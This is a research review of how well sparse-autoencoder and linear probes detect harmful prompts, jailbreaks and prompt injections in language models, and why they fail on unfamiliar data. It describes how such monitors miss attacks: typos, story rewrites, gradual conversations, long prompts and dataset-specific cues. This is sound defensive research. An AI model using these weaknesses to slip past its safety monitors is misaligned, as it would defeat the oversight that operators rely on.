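Two choices in this comparison favour the SAE, however. The baseline compared each image's activation with the average for clean images and the average for altered ones, rather than using a trained linear probe. The researchers also chose the layers where the SAE detector worked best in a test that moved from everyday to medical images, and then used the same layers for the baseline.

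### Which differences matter?

| Study | Concept | Change at test time | Better on the unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons | Translation and encoding | SAE latents, 0.96 against 0.90 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons | Synthetic to human-written prompts | Raw activations, slightly |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight varied tasks | Language, names, harder text | Raw activations, generally |
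| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence | English to other languages | Raw activations, at equal scores on familiar text |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Toxicity | One language to another | SAE latents at their best, but less consistent |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerability | Other kinds of question | Neither consistently |
| Goodfire | Personal information | Synthetic to real messages | SAE latents |

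The baseline's room for improvement fits part of this pattern. DeepMind's linear probe left almost none, whereas the SAEs at Anthropic and Goodfire succeeded where probes on raw activations had made many errors. But room for improvement does not guarantee that an SAE will do well. The living-room latent had an AUROC of 0.64 on French sentences, far from any ceiling, because it did not respond to French. A baseline may also make errors because it was badly designed, which is a concern in both of the successes.

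Tailored SAE training data is a weaker explanation. It helped at Anthropic, but DeepMind saw no significant benefit from adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's data. Goodfire trained its SAE on general web text and still got the better result. Extra data on a topic probably helps only when the SAE lacks latents needed for the task.

Goodfire also credits its small dictionary of 32,768 latents. A larger dictionary may split one concept into many narrow latents, and a probe with few training examples may then learn only some of them. Yet Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 30 times as many latents and did well on synthetic prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly affected accuracy on fresh examples, while SAEs with more active latents per token made clearly better probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results on spam from an SAE with 262,000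 latents than from one with 16,000. But the larger SAE also had fewer active latents (259 against 408), so its size may not have been the cause.

Newer SAE designs have not narrowed the gap much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations with known true features. The best design detected those features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. That gap appeared without any distribution shift, so part of the SAE probes' deficit on unfamiliar prompts may not come from poor transfer.

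The concept being detected probably matters too, but no study has varied it while keeping everything else fixed. Of the 2026 comparisons, Fomin's is the closest to DeepMind's. Fomin tested both tools on malicious prompts from datasets withheld from training.

A fairly small experiment could resolve the disagreement about languages. Researchers could translate one set of harmful and harmless prompts and run both versions through a single model. They could then compare probes on SAEs trained with and without extra text on the topic against a last-token probe, an attention probe and a prompted probe. If the SAE probes still did better on the translations, neither a weak baseline nor a difference between models could explain the result.

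## Do the classifiers detect harmful intent or recognise the datasets?

A classifier can score almost perfectly without detecting harmful intent if it can identify which dataset each prompt came from. When a dataset contains only malicious prompts, any feature that identifies the dataset, such as its formatting, also reveals the label.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. AdvBench and HarmBench supplied plain harmful requests like those in the DeepMind experiment. Other datasets contained jailbreaks, attempts to make a model reveal a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, document or tool output for an AI agent to read. "Malicious" is broader than "harmful intent" here, because the user in a prompt injection usually wants something harmless.

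In ordinary cross-validation, which tests on fresh prompts from the training datasets, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When each dataset was held out in turn (leave-one-dataset-out, or LODO), its AUROC fell to 0.912. In the same test, a probe on SAE latents scored 0.838 and a small neural network on raw activations scored 0.841.

The SAE probe's low score is only weak evidence against the argument for sparse probes, because this probe could use all 131,072 latents, which gave it many ways to recognise a dataset. The neural network used no SAE but was also more flexible than the linear probe, and it did about as badly. The SAE probe may therefore have done worse than the linear probe more because of its flexibility than because the SAE lost information. The SAE and linear probes also read different layers, though this probably mattered little.

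Much of the deficit comes from a few datasets. The table gives each probe's accuracy on some of the held-out datasets at a threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Main content | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 26.1% |
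| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| All 17, weighted by size | | 81.8% | 74.5% |

The SAE probe was more accurate than the linear probe on 9 of the 17 held-out datasets. (Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one for this test.) But the SAE probe's weighted average was 7.3 points lower, and BIPIA, the largest dataset, accounts for 5.3 of those points. On AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, the datasets closest to DeepMind's task, neither probe was consistently better.

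On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed, with the SAE probe right on 76.2% of held-out prompts and the linear probe on 68.3%. Fomin concludes that the linear probe's advantage is not universal, but the Gemma comparison uses only accuracy, which is misleading for the linear probe. Its AUROC was 0.920, slightly above the 0.912 on Llama, but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. It evidently ranked the prompts well, but 0.5 was a bad threshold for its scores. An SAE probe could be more accurate at that threshold without ranking prompts any better. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, with both probes at layer 50, the linear probe was slightly ahead, at 83.0% against 81.2%.

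The Enron emails show how a probe can come to rely on the type of document. The linear probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of unseen Enron emails when its training data included some of the others, but 17% when it included none. Most of the remaining training emails probably came from LLMail and BIPIA, where nearly every prompt contains an attack, so the email format itself had become a sign of malice. The problem also affects datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. Across five such datasets, accuracy was 12.5 points lower in the LODO test than in cross-validation.

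### Latents that depend on one dataset

Because each latent has its own weight in the SAE probe, Fomin could measure how much the weight depends on any single dataset. Let w_j be the weight of latent j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight after leaving out dataset D_i. The latent's coefficient retention is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j,

the share of the weight that survives the most damaging removal. Suppose a latent has a weight of 4.0 in the full classifier, and between 3.6 and 4.2 whichever dataset is missing, except that without one particular dataset the weight is 0.4. Its retention is 0.1. A negative value means that the weight changed sign, so a latent that had counted as evidence of an attack came to count against one.

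Fomin calls a latent a dataset shortcut if it keeps no more than half its weight. By this definition, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7.

Without this test, six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama would look like good detectors, because they fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when one prompt-injection dataset was left out. Selecting latents by their difference in averages, as several of the earlier studies did, favours latents like these.

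But low retention doesn't always mean a latent is a false cue. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplied nearly all the attempts to extract a password. A latent that detects such attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though it would be a genuine sign of that attack. Most of the large weights were also fairly stable, with 179 of the 200 largest keeping the same sign whichever dataset was left out.

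In one of Fomin's examples, the SAE probe correctly flagged a jailbreak that asks the model to play an unrestricted AI and explain how to make "energetic materials". The two latents that contributed most are described as "Toxic roleplay" and "Harmful AI responses", which fit the prompt. The third is described as "Non-English/encoding", which doesn't fit, because the prompt is in plain English. Either the description is wrong or the probe was partly right by accident.

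### Why removing the shortcuts changed so little

A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from SAE latents and 89.1% from raw activations at layer 31, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Raw activations at layer 27, where the SAE was trained, gave 86.4%. Datasets were therefore easier to identify from the latents than from the activations the SAE encoded, though the classifier on latents had 32 times as many inputs. A harm classifier could use dataset identity, but these results don't establish that it does. Datasets differ in subject as well as style, so a person could also tell some of them apart, such as Enron emails and jailbreaks.

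Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts on Llama to test whether the SAE probe relied on them. The average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell only slightly, from 0.867 to 0.866. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

The most likely reason is that the latents are redundant. A set of emails might be recognisable from its headers, greetings, signatures or line breaks, and an SAE with 131,072 latents may have several for each. If one is removed, the others still carry the same information. Removing 14 latents therefore can't show whether the classifier recognises datasets in general, and Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop from cross-validation to LODO.

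In a more informative test, Fomin found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset and removed them before training the linear probe. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, though it should have risen if these directions had carried only false cues. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21 points on LLMail and a loss of 34 on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that help detect attacks, so deleting them also removes information the probe needs. Other standard remedies, such as giving every dataset equal influence in training, changed accuracy by at most one point.

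### Trigger words and phrasing

To find out which superficial cues probes learn, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the final layer of several models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. On unfamiliar datasets, they detected 0% to 31% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the model and the training set.

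Catching none of HarmBench is worse than guessing, which suggests that some cue was misleading. Smith and colleagues noticed in their own data that HarmBench consists of instructions, while Alpaca mixes instructions and questions. A classifier trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions can learn that questions are harmful and instructions are harmless, and it will then label harmful instructions harmless. These results also depend on a fixed threshold, so the classifiers' AUROCs on the same prompts may have been much better.

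Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions from AdvBench and HarmBench, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The original phrasing was therefore enough to cause most of the false positives. The rephrasing may also have helped by making the prompts sound more like those in Alpaca, which a language model wrote too.

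Vocabulary mattered too. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless ways.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness, but their evidence shows this only for probes trained on data where superficial patterns are enough. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also got 84% to 100% right on new prompts, so a probe could do well without learning anything deeper. The probes' training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, so training never penalised a probe for classifying such prompts as harmful.

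When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts from two harmful and two harmless datasets. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the failure lay in what the probes had learned to detect.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Better training data should help if this diagnosis is right. The probes Tsatsos trained on XSTest learned more than vocabulary, but the improvement only partly carried over to OR-Bench. There they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, depending on the model, and 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

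A probe that detected only alarming language would flag the two OR-Bench groups about equally often, and one that detected only harm would flag almost none of the harmless prompts. The results for these probes fell between the two. The toxicity labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process and aren't perfect, so some of the probes' false alarms may be borderline cases.

Tsatsos mainly wanted to find out whether a probe still works when a developer trains a new model from an old one. He trained each probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on OR-Bench, mostly upwards. A probe's score changes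 only when an activation moves along the probe's weights, so an activation can shift a lot in perpendicular directions without affecting the score.

If a probe still works after a change of model, that doesn't show it detects harm. Tsatsos also built directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of these rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. A probe for a superficial cue might work just as well after the change. The threshold was less stable than the ranking, and on the reasoning models the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

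Other evidence suggests that probes can generalise well on harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer found a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models and on three benchmarks not used to fit it. A hundred labelled examples of each kind were enough to fit it. But the direction depended on the pooling rule, and removing the direction found at the last token left the one found with max-pooling almost intact. Good transfer therefore doesn't mean that a probe has found the model's one concept of harmful intent, since several different ways of reading the activations can separate the same prompts.

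### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models can judge harm when asked, so a probe might do better on activations taken just after such a question. Tillman and Mossing had already found that this helps. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used LODO on 13 datasets and three models to test which part of the question matters.

They added a short instruction to the end of every prompt and trained a linear probe on the activation at the instruction's last token. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's reply doesn't change. In one version, the instruction was to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. In another, the classes were "A" and "B", with no explanation. Because every prompt gets the same instruction, the added text cannot reveal the label.

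The table shows how much each instruction changed the linear probe's AUROC, averaged over the nine datasets with malicious prompts.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.001 | +0.013 | +0.001 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.004 | +0.006 | +0.008 |
| Classify it as A or B | +0.036 | +0.027 | +0.012 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.032 | +0.006 |

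Meaningless labels helped about as much as meaningful ones. On Llama and Gemma, asking for a classification improved the ranking, but naming harm as the criterion added little. Qwen improved less, perhaps because its probe already performed well.

The results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91, but just telling the model to read carefully raised it to 0.88. That simpler instruction has a poor average mostly because it lowered the AUROC on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63.

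The meaning of the labels mattered much more at a strict threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the malicious-or-benign instruction increased the share of malicious prompts caught on Llama by 20 percentage points, while the A-or-B instruction reduced it by 8.

David and Fomin's measurements on Gemma also bear on whether probes recognise datasets. For each source of malicious prompts, they computed the direction from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one. With no added instruction, the average cosine similarity between directions from different sources was only 0.18 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). A direction computed from all sources but one separated the remaining source from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.74. With a classification instruction, the average similarity rose to 0.90 and the AUROC to about 0.93.

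Without the instruction, then, a Gemma probe trained on one dataset would mostly learn what is peculiar to that dataset. But even an unrelated sentence raised the AUROC to about 0.93, so part of the improvement comes from reading a later token. On Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 with no instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

Adding text to a prompt may also protect probes against smaller disturbances, such as typos. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports that a probe had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.998 on 29 datasets, but that ordinary typos can break such probes. Adding a generic instruction to the end of the prompt made the readings more robust.

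### Long prompts and conversations

A probe can also fail on unfamiliar prompts when it has learned a useful direction but combines the tokens badly. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, an averaging probe failed this way on cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts. An attention probe trained on short prompts did almost as badly, missing 88% of these attacks. It missed only 1.3% when its training data included long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. The team's selected probe largely avoided the problem without long training prompts, because it takes the highest score over short windows of text.

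Conversations that turn malicious gradually were harder to detect. The averaging probe missed 63% of them and the selected probe 26%, even though the training data included conversations of this kind. The selected probe also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify both kinds of attack, and it missed 14% of the conversations and 21% of the stories. These attacks change how the user expresses the harmful request, and better pooling alone didn't solve the problem.

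### How much did DeepMind's score depend on its test set?

The choice of datasets contributed a lot to the linear probe's 0.999 in DeepMind's experiment. Smith and colleagues trained on HarmBench and took the harmful requests in their OOD set from AdvBench. Later results suggest this is the easier direction. Without an added instruction, David and Fomin's AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99 on all three models when they held out AdvBench, but between 0.81 and 0.89 when they held out HarmBench. Their training data was much broader than DeepMind's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but training on AdvBench and testing on HarmBench would be an easy way to check.

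Trigger words alone cannot explain the score, though, because DeepMind reworded requests to make them harmless while keeping their alarming text. The classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested were not trained on such examples, which may explain much of the difference.

But the linear probe could have used differences in style between datasets. Apart from the reworded prompts, the harmful and harmless examples in DeepMind's OOD set came from different sources. When Tsatsos took both kinds from OR-Bench, the linear probes' AUROCs were between 0.67 and 0.84. Those probes had only 450 training prompts and used activations from base models, so part of the difference from DeepMind's result may not be due to the test set.

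On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's lead over SAE probes persisted when Fomin used a much wider range of datasets, at least in pooled AUROC. But the SAE probe did better on more than half of those datasets individually, and it was more accurate overall on Gemma-3-27B. Operators should therefore not expect a linear probe to be near-perfect on unfamiliar attacks, and which kind of probe does better can change with the model and the dataset.

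## What does a large gap say about the concepts each tool finds?

A difference in AUROC can have several causes. If the linear probe scores higher, the SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. The SAE probe may score higher because it found the right concept, or just because it pools tokens better. Some follow-up measurements that take fairly little compute can separate many of these possibilities.

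### Four explanations for a linear probe's win

Smith and colleagues listed four explanations for their result and guessed that a mix of them was at work.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. A sparse probe would then do badly even on a perfect SAE, while the linear probe succeeded by adding up many concepts. Smith and colleagues considered this a possible fundamental problem with SAEs, because concepts like harmful intent are what safety researchers want to find. The gap could also mean only that harmful intent is fuzzy and depends on the values of whoever labels the prompts, though Smith and colleagues found it surprising that a linear probe would then generalise so well. If harmful intent does depend on many concepts, a sparse probe should need many latents even on fresh prompts, and a probe on the reconstruction should do as well as one on the original activations.

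The SAE may have learned the right concepts but detect them unreliably. A latent for violence might fire on most violent requests and miss others for no obvious reason. The latents that the probe selects would then have sensible descriptions but fail to fire on some prompts that fit them. Adding more latents to the probe should quickly improve detection, because some would fire on prompts that others miss.

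The dictionary may lack some of the needed directions, so the sparse probe has to approximate them with the available latents. In that case even a probe on the full reconstruction should do worse than the linear probe. A larger dictionary, or one trained on more relevant text, should narrow the gap.

Finally, the SAE may have latents that capture spurious cues as well as others capture the true signal. This alone would mean only that the SAE probe has no advantage, since a linear probe can read the same cues. The SAE probe would lose by a lot only if the limit on the number of latents also excluded the true signal, as when a 1-sparse probe picks the formatting latent S over T. In that case, deleting the spurious latents should lower scores on fresh prompts and raise them out of distribution.

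| Measurement | Many concepts | Badly learned latents | Missing directions | Spurious cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | No loss | Little loss, if other latents fill in | Clear loss | No loss |
| Raising k | Gap closes slowly, even on fresh prompts | Gap closes quickly | Gap levels off above zero | Gap closes once the true signal gets in |
| Larger dictionary | No help | May make things worse | Helps | No help |
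| Adding back the residual | No better than adding the reconstruction | Perhaps slightly better | Much better | No better |
| Reading the chosen latents | Each covers one kind of harm | Right descriptions, missed cases | Loosely related to harm | Formatting, style or source |

Adding back the residual (the SAE's reconstruction error) does little to show which explanation is right. The latents and the residual together contain the whole activation, so a probe that gets both should come close to the linear probe either way, as it did for Bricken and colleagues. A better test tries the residual and the reconstruction separately as extra inputs to the sparse probe. If only the residual helps, the SAE has lost useful information. If the reconstruction helps as much, the SAE kept the information, but not in the few latents the probe had selected.

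### Applying the measurements to DeepMind's result

The out-of-distribution losses on reconstructions, 0.048 and 0.039, are evidence that neither a complicated concept nor a set of spurious cues fully explains the gap, since neither would make the reconstruction worse than the original activation. But retraining the probe may have caused the loss. Applying the original linear probe's weights w to the reconstructions without retraining would test this, because the probe's scores would then differ only by w·(h − ĥ). If the AUROC stayed near 0.999, the SAE had kept the information that the linear probe uses, and retraining had caused the loss.

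Raising k to five or more latents closed most of the gap. This would not happen if the concept were scattered over hundreds of latents, so the many-concepts explanation is less likely, at least in a strong form. Kantamneni and colleagues had a more plausible case of a scattered concept in one of their shifted tasks, recognising politicians among historical figures, which they concluded needed all eight of the latents they had selected.

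The improvement from fine-tuning on chat data suggests that latents were missing or badly learned. But adding the probes' own training prompts made no clear difference, and it should have helped if the dictionary had merely lacked examples of harmful requests.

Spurious cues are harder to rule out. By cleaning the data, the team in effect pruned latents such as the one for question marks, and any remaining cues should be visible among the latents that the final sparse probes selected.

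Pruning can be hard to interpret, though. When Bricken and colleagues deleted the latent for academic formatting and retrained their classifier, it did worse on most of the synthetic test sets and about the same on prompts written by people. Removing a spurious cue should lower the synthetic scores, but it should also raise the scores on human-written prompts. Other latents may have taken over its role, as seems to have happened when Fomin removed 14 dataset shortcuts.

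Fomin also tried discounting suspicious latents, rather than deleting them, when explaining a verdict. A latent's usual contribution to the score is its value times its weight. Fomin multiplies this by the latent's retention, so latents that depend on a single dataset count for less. This changed the list of the 20 most influential latents for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The latents that dropped out had an average retention of 0.27, compared with 0.99 for their replacements, but such a difference is almost inevitable because the formula favors latents with high retention. Better support comes from the finding that latents that kept more than half their weight did better on four other measures of quality, including how well a latent separates malicious from harmless prompts.

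### Latents that miss part of their concept

Researchers usually describe a latent by reading texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give the example of a latent for harmful requests, where the texts that activate it may all be harmful requests even if it misses most harmful requests. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those already known to activate it. To measure this, they show a language model 15 texts that activate the latent, ask the model to write 10 more of the same kind, and count how many of the new texts activate the latent.

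They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, from the Gemma Scope collection that DeepMind also used. Most latents did well, but some with clear meanings did not. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

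About 6% of the interpretable latents were unreliable by this measure. The share could be higher across the whole dictionary, because the test excluded 79% of the sampled latents, which were either rare or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. A larger dictionary may therefore add missing directions while making the existing latents less reliable, which makes dictionary size harder to use as a test.

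Low sensitivity limits the AUROC of a probe on one latent. Suppose a latent fires on half of all harmful prompts and on no harmless ones. The harmful prompts it misses get the same score as the harmless ones, and AUROC counts each tie as half a win, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Five such latents with independent misses would together miss only one harmful prompt in 32, so a probe on all five would reach about 0.98.

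This resembles DeepMind's results, in which one latent did badly and five did well. But five reliable latents, each covering a different kind of harm, could produce the same improvement. Researchers would have to read the prompts that each latent misses to tell the two explanations apart. A latent for violence should activate on a request about a stabbing but not on one about forgery.

Mei and Ma trained linear safety classifiers on SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful and harmless prompts in their original wording. They then froze the classifiers and applied them to altered versions of other prompts, with added context, formatting wrappers or small edits. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the individual verdicts changed.

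For each prompt and kind of change, Mei and Ma typically found about 20 latents that moved in the same direction in several versions of the prompt. Restoring only those latents to their original values in other versions of the prompt removed about 72% of the classifier's errors. The latents had suitable values on the original prompt, so missing directions are not a good explanation for these errors.

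The latents that caused the failure often did not have the largest weights. A latent's effect on the score is its weight times the change in its activation, so a latent with a weight of 0.5 that changes by 4 shifts the score more than one with a weight of 3 that changes by 0.1. In both models, the latents that Mei and Ma selected for changing repeatedly shifted the score about twice as much, on average, as those with the largest weights. Inspecting only the top-weighted latents of a failed SAE probe may therefore miss the ones that caused the failure.

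The fault could still lie in the model rather than the SAE. Some jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal in the activations, and an accurate SAE would reproduce that. Running a linear probe on the same altered prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. If the probe still correctly classified prompts that the SAE classifier now got wrong, the activations still contained the signal and the latents had not captured it.

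### Missing directions and new combinations

Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from an SAE's dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Concepts specific to harmful requests are probably rare in the general text most SAEs are trained on, so SAEs may miss them.

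An SAE's dictionary can also be full of directions that are slightly or badly wrong, and new combinations of concepts expose these errors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' test with new pairings, the label depends only on concept 1, which always appears with concept 2 in training. A classifier that partly tracks concept 2 therefore does well until the pairing changes.

Both tools did badly on this test. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an OOD accuracy of about 0.83, and SAE latents were not consistently better. An older form of dictionary learning, which searches for the best code for each input separately, reached 0.92. In a smaller test, it also improved greatly with more training data, while the SAEs did not. But with thousands of concepts, it too learned poor directions and fell behind the linear probe.

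So even when a linear probe beats an SAE, a better dictionary might beat both. Nobody has shown this for harmful intent, or for any shift of this kind in real text. On eight ordinary text tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method was right 95.8% of the time, the linear probe 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%, but the test examples did not combine concepts in new ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts.

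DeepMind's linear probe scored 0.999, so its test probably contained few combinations that defeat a linear classifier.

### Rival explanations for an SAE probe's win

Several aspects of the experiment could give the SAE probe a large win even if it hasn't found the real concept. Most of them were present in at least one of the published wins.

| Rival explanation | Published case | Control |
|---|---|---|
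| Pooling | Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each entry of the raw activations | An attention probe on raw activations |
| Regularisation | Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty for latents and L2 for raw activations | The same L1 penalty on another set of directions |
| Non-linearity | Goodfire used decision trees on latents | Random directions with the same kind of threshold |
| Specialised SAE data | Bricken and colleagues added biology text | An SAE trained on general text only |
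| Weak baseline | Possible in both cases | Equal tuning, and a prompted linear probe |

Training a linear classifier on the SAE's pre-activations (its latents' values before the threshold) helps separate the effect of regularisation from that of non-linearity. At a single token, this classifier can compute only what an ordinary linear probe could, so if it still transfers better, the advantage comes from how the regularisation penalty works along the SAE's directions. If the advantage appears only with the final latents, it comes from the threshold.

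Formatting can also create a gap in either direction. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE classifiers worked well only if the language model, the SAE and the classifier all used data that marked the human's and the assistant's turns the same way. A mismatch that affects only the SAE's training data would lower the SAE probe's performance for reasons unrelated to the concepts the SAE learned.

The most general control replaces the SAE's dictionary with one that has learned no concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with part of the network frozen at random values. One version froze the decoder's directions, so only the encoder could learn. Another froze the encoder's directions, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. They then picked the single best latent for tasks such as recognising a profession, a language or the topic of a news story.

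With about 225 latents active per token, the best latent was right 70% of the time in both the ordinary SAE and the one with a random decoder. With a random encoder it was right 65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, and in a dictionary that large some latents will match almost any label by chance. A single latent that separates harmful from harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept, unless it clearly beats the best latent from a random dictionary of the same size.

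Korznikov and colleagues tested random dictionaries only on ordinary examples, so it is an open question how well they work on unfamiliar prompts. They may do worse there, because a chance match to the training prompts may not hold on other prompts. If so, OOD tests would be better than ordinary ones for identifying a good SAE.

Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are a second useful control. They can be computed from the same text the SAE was trained on, including any specialised text, which removes the SAE's advantage of having seen it. There are at most as many components as entries in the activation, too few to match a dictionary of 131,072 latents, so the comparison should give both probes the same number of directions, selected by the same rule. Kantamneni and colleagues included regression on principal components among their baselines, but not in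 their tests on shifted data.

An SAE probe that beat both controls on unfamiliar prompts would be good evidence that its learned directions matter. Kantamneni and colleagues found something close to this on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from the label on a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents, and logistic regression on raw activations did considerably worse.

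A latent learned without labels cannot fit labelling errors, which probably explains its success on these sentences. But the three classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. The corrected labels also came from language models, which may classify grammar similarly to the model that the SAE was trained on.

### A near tie

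When both probes score near-perfectly, there is no room for a gap, but a tie at a lower score can be informative, depending on the kind of SAE probe. A probe on all the latents can almost reproduce the linear probe's score, so a tie may mean only that the two are the same classifier in different forms. A 5-sparse probe is much more constrained. If it ties with the linear probe, its five latents probably hold most of the usable signal, and a person can examine what they represent.

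Comparing errors is one way to check whether an SAE probe that comes close to the baseline also works differently from it. Suppose each probe misses 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If they miss the same 100, they are probably relying on the same signal or the same shortcut. If their misses are independent, they have only about 10 in common, and a monitor that raised an alarm whenever either probe did would catch about 990 of the prompts but would also raise more false alarms.

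Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Each probe was clearly better on some of Fomin's datasets, and a different mix of datasets could have made their average scores nearly equal.

### Does a good linear probe mean the model has one concept of harmful intent?

A linear probe can detect harmful intent perfectly in a model that has no such concept. A model might have separate directions for violence, theft and drug-making, all at right angles and of length 1, with each harmful prompt having a value of 1 along one direction and 0 along the others. A probe whose weights are the sum of the three directions gives every harmful prompt a score of 1. If harmless prompts have no component along these directions, they score 0, and the AUROC is 1.0. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that the linear probe captures a mixture of many concepts, while the SAE correctly keeps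 them apart.

Such a probe would give a request for help with forgery a score of 0, because forgery has its own direction. Holding out whole kinds of harm is therefore a better test of a shared concept than holding out datasets or jailbreaks. Fomin's linear probe became much less accurate on AdvBench and HarmBench when its training data excluded the entire category of harmful requests, which suggests that it had partly learned a mixture. However, accuracy at a fixed threshold can exaggerate this kind of drop.

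Heindrich and colleagues directly compared linear probes for answerability with SAE latents. Probes trained with different random seeds had very similar directions. No single latent pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. The most accurate latent was the closest single match, and combinations of latents were closer. The probes had found a stable direction that the SAE divided among several latents. This could mean that answerability is a mixture of concepts, or that the SAE split one real concept into pieces.

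Even a direction that exists in the model may play little part in its behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, using the same model and layer as DeepMind's experiment. They told the model to judge factual statements "True" or "False" and to give the wrong answer. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They tested whether the latents that matter most to the probe also matter to the model's answer.

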